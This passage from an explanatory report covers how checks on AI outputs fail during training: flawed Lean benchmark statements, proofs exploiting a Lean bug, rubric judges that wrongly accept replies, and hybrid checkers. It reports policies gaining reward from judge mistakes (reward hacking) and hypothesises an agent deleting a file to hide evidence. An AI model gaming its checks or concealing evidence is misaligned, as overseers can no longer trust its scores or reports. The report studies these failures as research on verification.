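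Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such errors in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions containing 10,318 problems. The same fault can appear several times because many versions share problems. A warning about division by zero may also be harmless. The programs proved that something was wrong for 398 of the warnings. Half of those came from one benchmark, ProverBench, and concerned axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

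These faults can move a model's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Other statements were easier than the problems they were meant to express, and when researchers repaired such statements in another benchmark, ProofNet, the models' pass rates fell. These faults can also make a model appear to settle an open question. The AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

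The checking software can also have faults. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear accepted without the kernel's usual check. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

### Judging the formal statement

In autumn 2026, five physicists and mathematicians examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that a computer determines whether such a proof is valid. It was harder to tell whether the theorem OpenAI had proved was the one it announced.

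In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but confirming the result took experts who knew what the theory had to satisfy. The group also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and proof checkers do not examine attribution.

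Such a review can be a large job. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The successful proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, since many mistakes would have made the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

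Readers also need to know which theorem the Lean code covers. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Even when the theorem is the same, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this is true of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A Lean proof can therefore establish a theorem without guaranteeing that the written argument is correct.

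Language models can help with the review, but they also make mistakes. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used two models instead. One translated each Lean statement back into English, and the other compared the translation with the original claim.

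*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a statement that passed a comparison of this kind even though its assumptions contradicted one another. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a proof of that statement would have shown nothing. The project now applies a changed-meaning test to proofs, replacing a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checking whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof did not depend on the original conclusion.

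*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) used a GPT-6 Astra agent to search for contradictions in the published results its proof relied on. The agent found two sources with wrong claims. For *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), mathematicians reviewed the formal statements separately from the proofs and settled ambiguities before later work could build on them.

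### Rubrics in medicine and science

Most advice can't be checked by running a test or proving a theorem. A rubric replaces the question "Is this a good reply?" with a list of criteria. A language model judges whether the reply meets each one, and the reward combines the results.

Grading with a rubric can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits one. Suppose a rubric for advice about a child's fever requires the reply to say when to see a doctor. If the judge gives credit to a reply that never says so, the judge has made a mistake. But if a reply meets every criterion and also recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, and no criterion covers doses, even a judge that marks every item correctly will give it full marks, because the error is in the rubric.

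Gupta and Joshi describe trials in which a weak judge, measured against a panel of leading models, had a wrong-acceptance rate of 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones. Its wrong-rejection rates were lower, at 6.8% and 4.4% respectively. They also report that on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56%, little better than guessing, to 85%.

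As training went on, the weak judge's errors accounted for more of a medical policy's gains. At first, the policy had not really met 39% of the criteria for which it gained new credit. By the end, the share was 65%. The policy may have run out of easy ways to improve and so gained more from the judge's mistakes.

A strong judge showed no such trend, but the rubric still had gaps. Judges that compared whole replies without a rubric preferred the original model's reply on 78.4% of prompts, which shows that higher rubric scores did not lead to overall preference. This doesn't prove that the replies had become worse, because those judges may have had preferences about form.

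The quality of the criteria matters in training too. Policies trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, compared with 35.9 for policies trained on rubrics written with one. In another study, reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered it much less. Training with a checklist-based judge produced better policies than training with specialized reward models, even though the judge was less accurate on RewardBench.

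### Combining rules, models and solvers

Rule-based and learned checkers tend to make opposite errors, which is a reason to combine them. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds on 750 answers to hard-to-verify mathematics problems.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strictest rules | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rules | 68.4% | 0.0% |
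| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The HERO method uses the rules to accept or reject each answer, and the reward model to rank answers within each group. Rejected answers receive a reward between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α and β are both 0.1, for example, an accepted answer gets at least 0.9 and a rejected one at most 0.1, whatever the reward model's score. On tests with hard-to-verify answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for rules alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

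The gate gives less protection when the rules reject every answer in a group. The reward model then determines all the differences in reward, and if training divides by the standard deviation, as in the GRPO formula, a small difference counts as much as a large one. Training could then reinforce the reward model's preference for form, if it has one. The risk may be manageable, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a process reward model only when every answer failed and avoided the reward hacking seen when that model supplied the whole reward.

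Another combination uses less compute because it has a model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. One such system, TinyV, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower. The similar combination that Huang and colleagues tested gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

For logic puzzles, a solver can check each step of the reasoning. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write its steps both in words and in a formal language. The solver rewards a step that follows from the clues and adds something to the earlier steps. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each live in a different house, numbered 1 to 3, and the clues are that Anna lives in house 1 and Ben doesn't live in house 2. "Ben lives in house 3" is valid and new. "Ben doesn't live in house 1" is then valid but adds nothing, and "Carl lives in house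 3" contradicts the clues. Without the test for novelty, a model could collect rewards by repeating itself.

This method raised accuracy by up to 15.4 points on one set of puzzles and 11.4 on another, compared with the best method that rewarded only outcomes. But the model being trained also translates the clues into formal language. The solver checks that the translated clues are consistent and give a unique answer, and a wrong translation can pass both checks.

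### Occasional outside verification

A developer may have no answer key, or too few resources to run a reliable check on every answer. One alternative is to reward whatever answer the policy gives most often. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced accuracy from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising, because the policy could earn reward by giving the same wrong answer repeatedly.

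A modest amount of outside evidence can prevent this collapse. One system required a Lean proof of the most common answer before rewarding it. A model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 from training with the true answers, even though only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right. In another study, adding correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.

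How the system uses the evidence also matters. Only 25 to 39% of the answers one tool accepted were correct, but using it to adjust the weight of each vote still improved on majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using it to discard answers made results worse.

### Cost, coverage and the two tests

| Check | What it can cover | Same-meaning test | Changed-meaning test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
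| Running unit tests | Programs and measurable outputs | Ignores layout and names, but may reject a different correct solution | Misses changes that affect only untested behavior |
| Checking a formal proof | Claims that someone can state formally | Can't accept a correct argument until someone formalizes it | Catches invalid steps, but not a wrong statement |
| Judging against a rubric | Replies for which someone can list criteria | Depends on the judge | Misses changes outside the criteria, and others if the judge errs |

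Tests take little effort to run once they exist, but much more to get right. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, an average of about 33 minutes for each task in the benchmark. Afterward, 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch. The tests don't measure code quality, which METR's maintainers also cared about.

Formal proofs can take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post reports that compiling it required borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rubrics are the easiest of the three checks to extend to a new subject, because a developer needs only new criteria, but they depend most on a model that reads text.

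### Tasks that remain out of reach

None of these trials tested a check for intent. If two AI agents delete the same file, one by mistake and the other to hide evidence, a test that looks for the file afterward will give the same result for both. A formal proof would first need a definition of intent that applies to a record of actions, and a judge using a rubric would still have to infer the motive.

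Manipulation is difficult to check for because it depends on how a conversation affects a person, perhaps over weeks, and a developer can't observe how a different reply would have affected the same person. A rubric can list known tactics, such as false urgency, but someone can also manipulate a person by choosing which true facts to mention.

Rubrics can be used to grade some open-ended advice, as the medical trials show, though a reply can meet the criteria without being the one that judges prefer overall. Grading with a rubric is harder for a question such as whether to leave a job, because a good answer depends on the person's savings, health and family. A rubric written in advance can at best require the model to ask about them.
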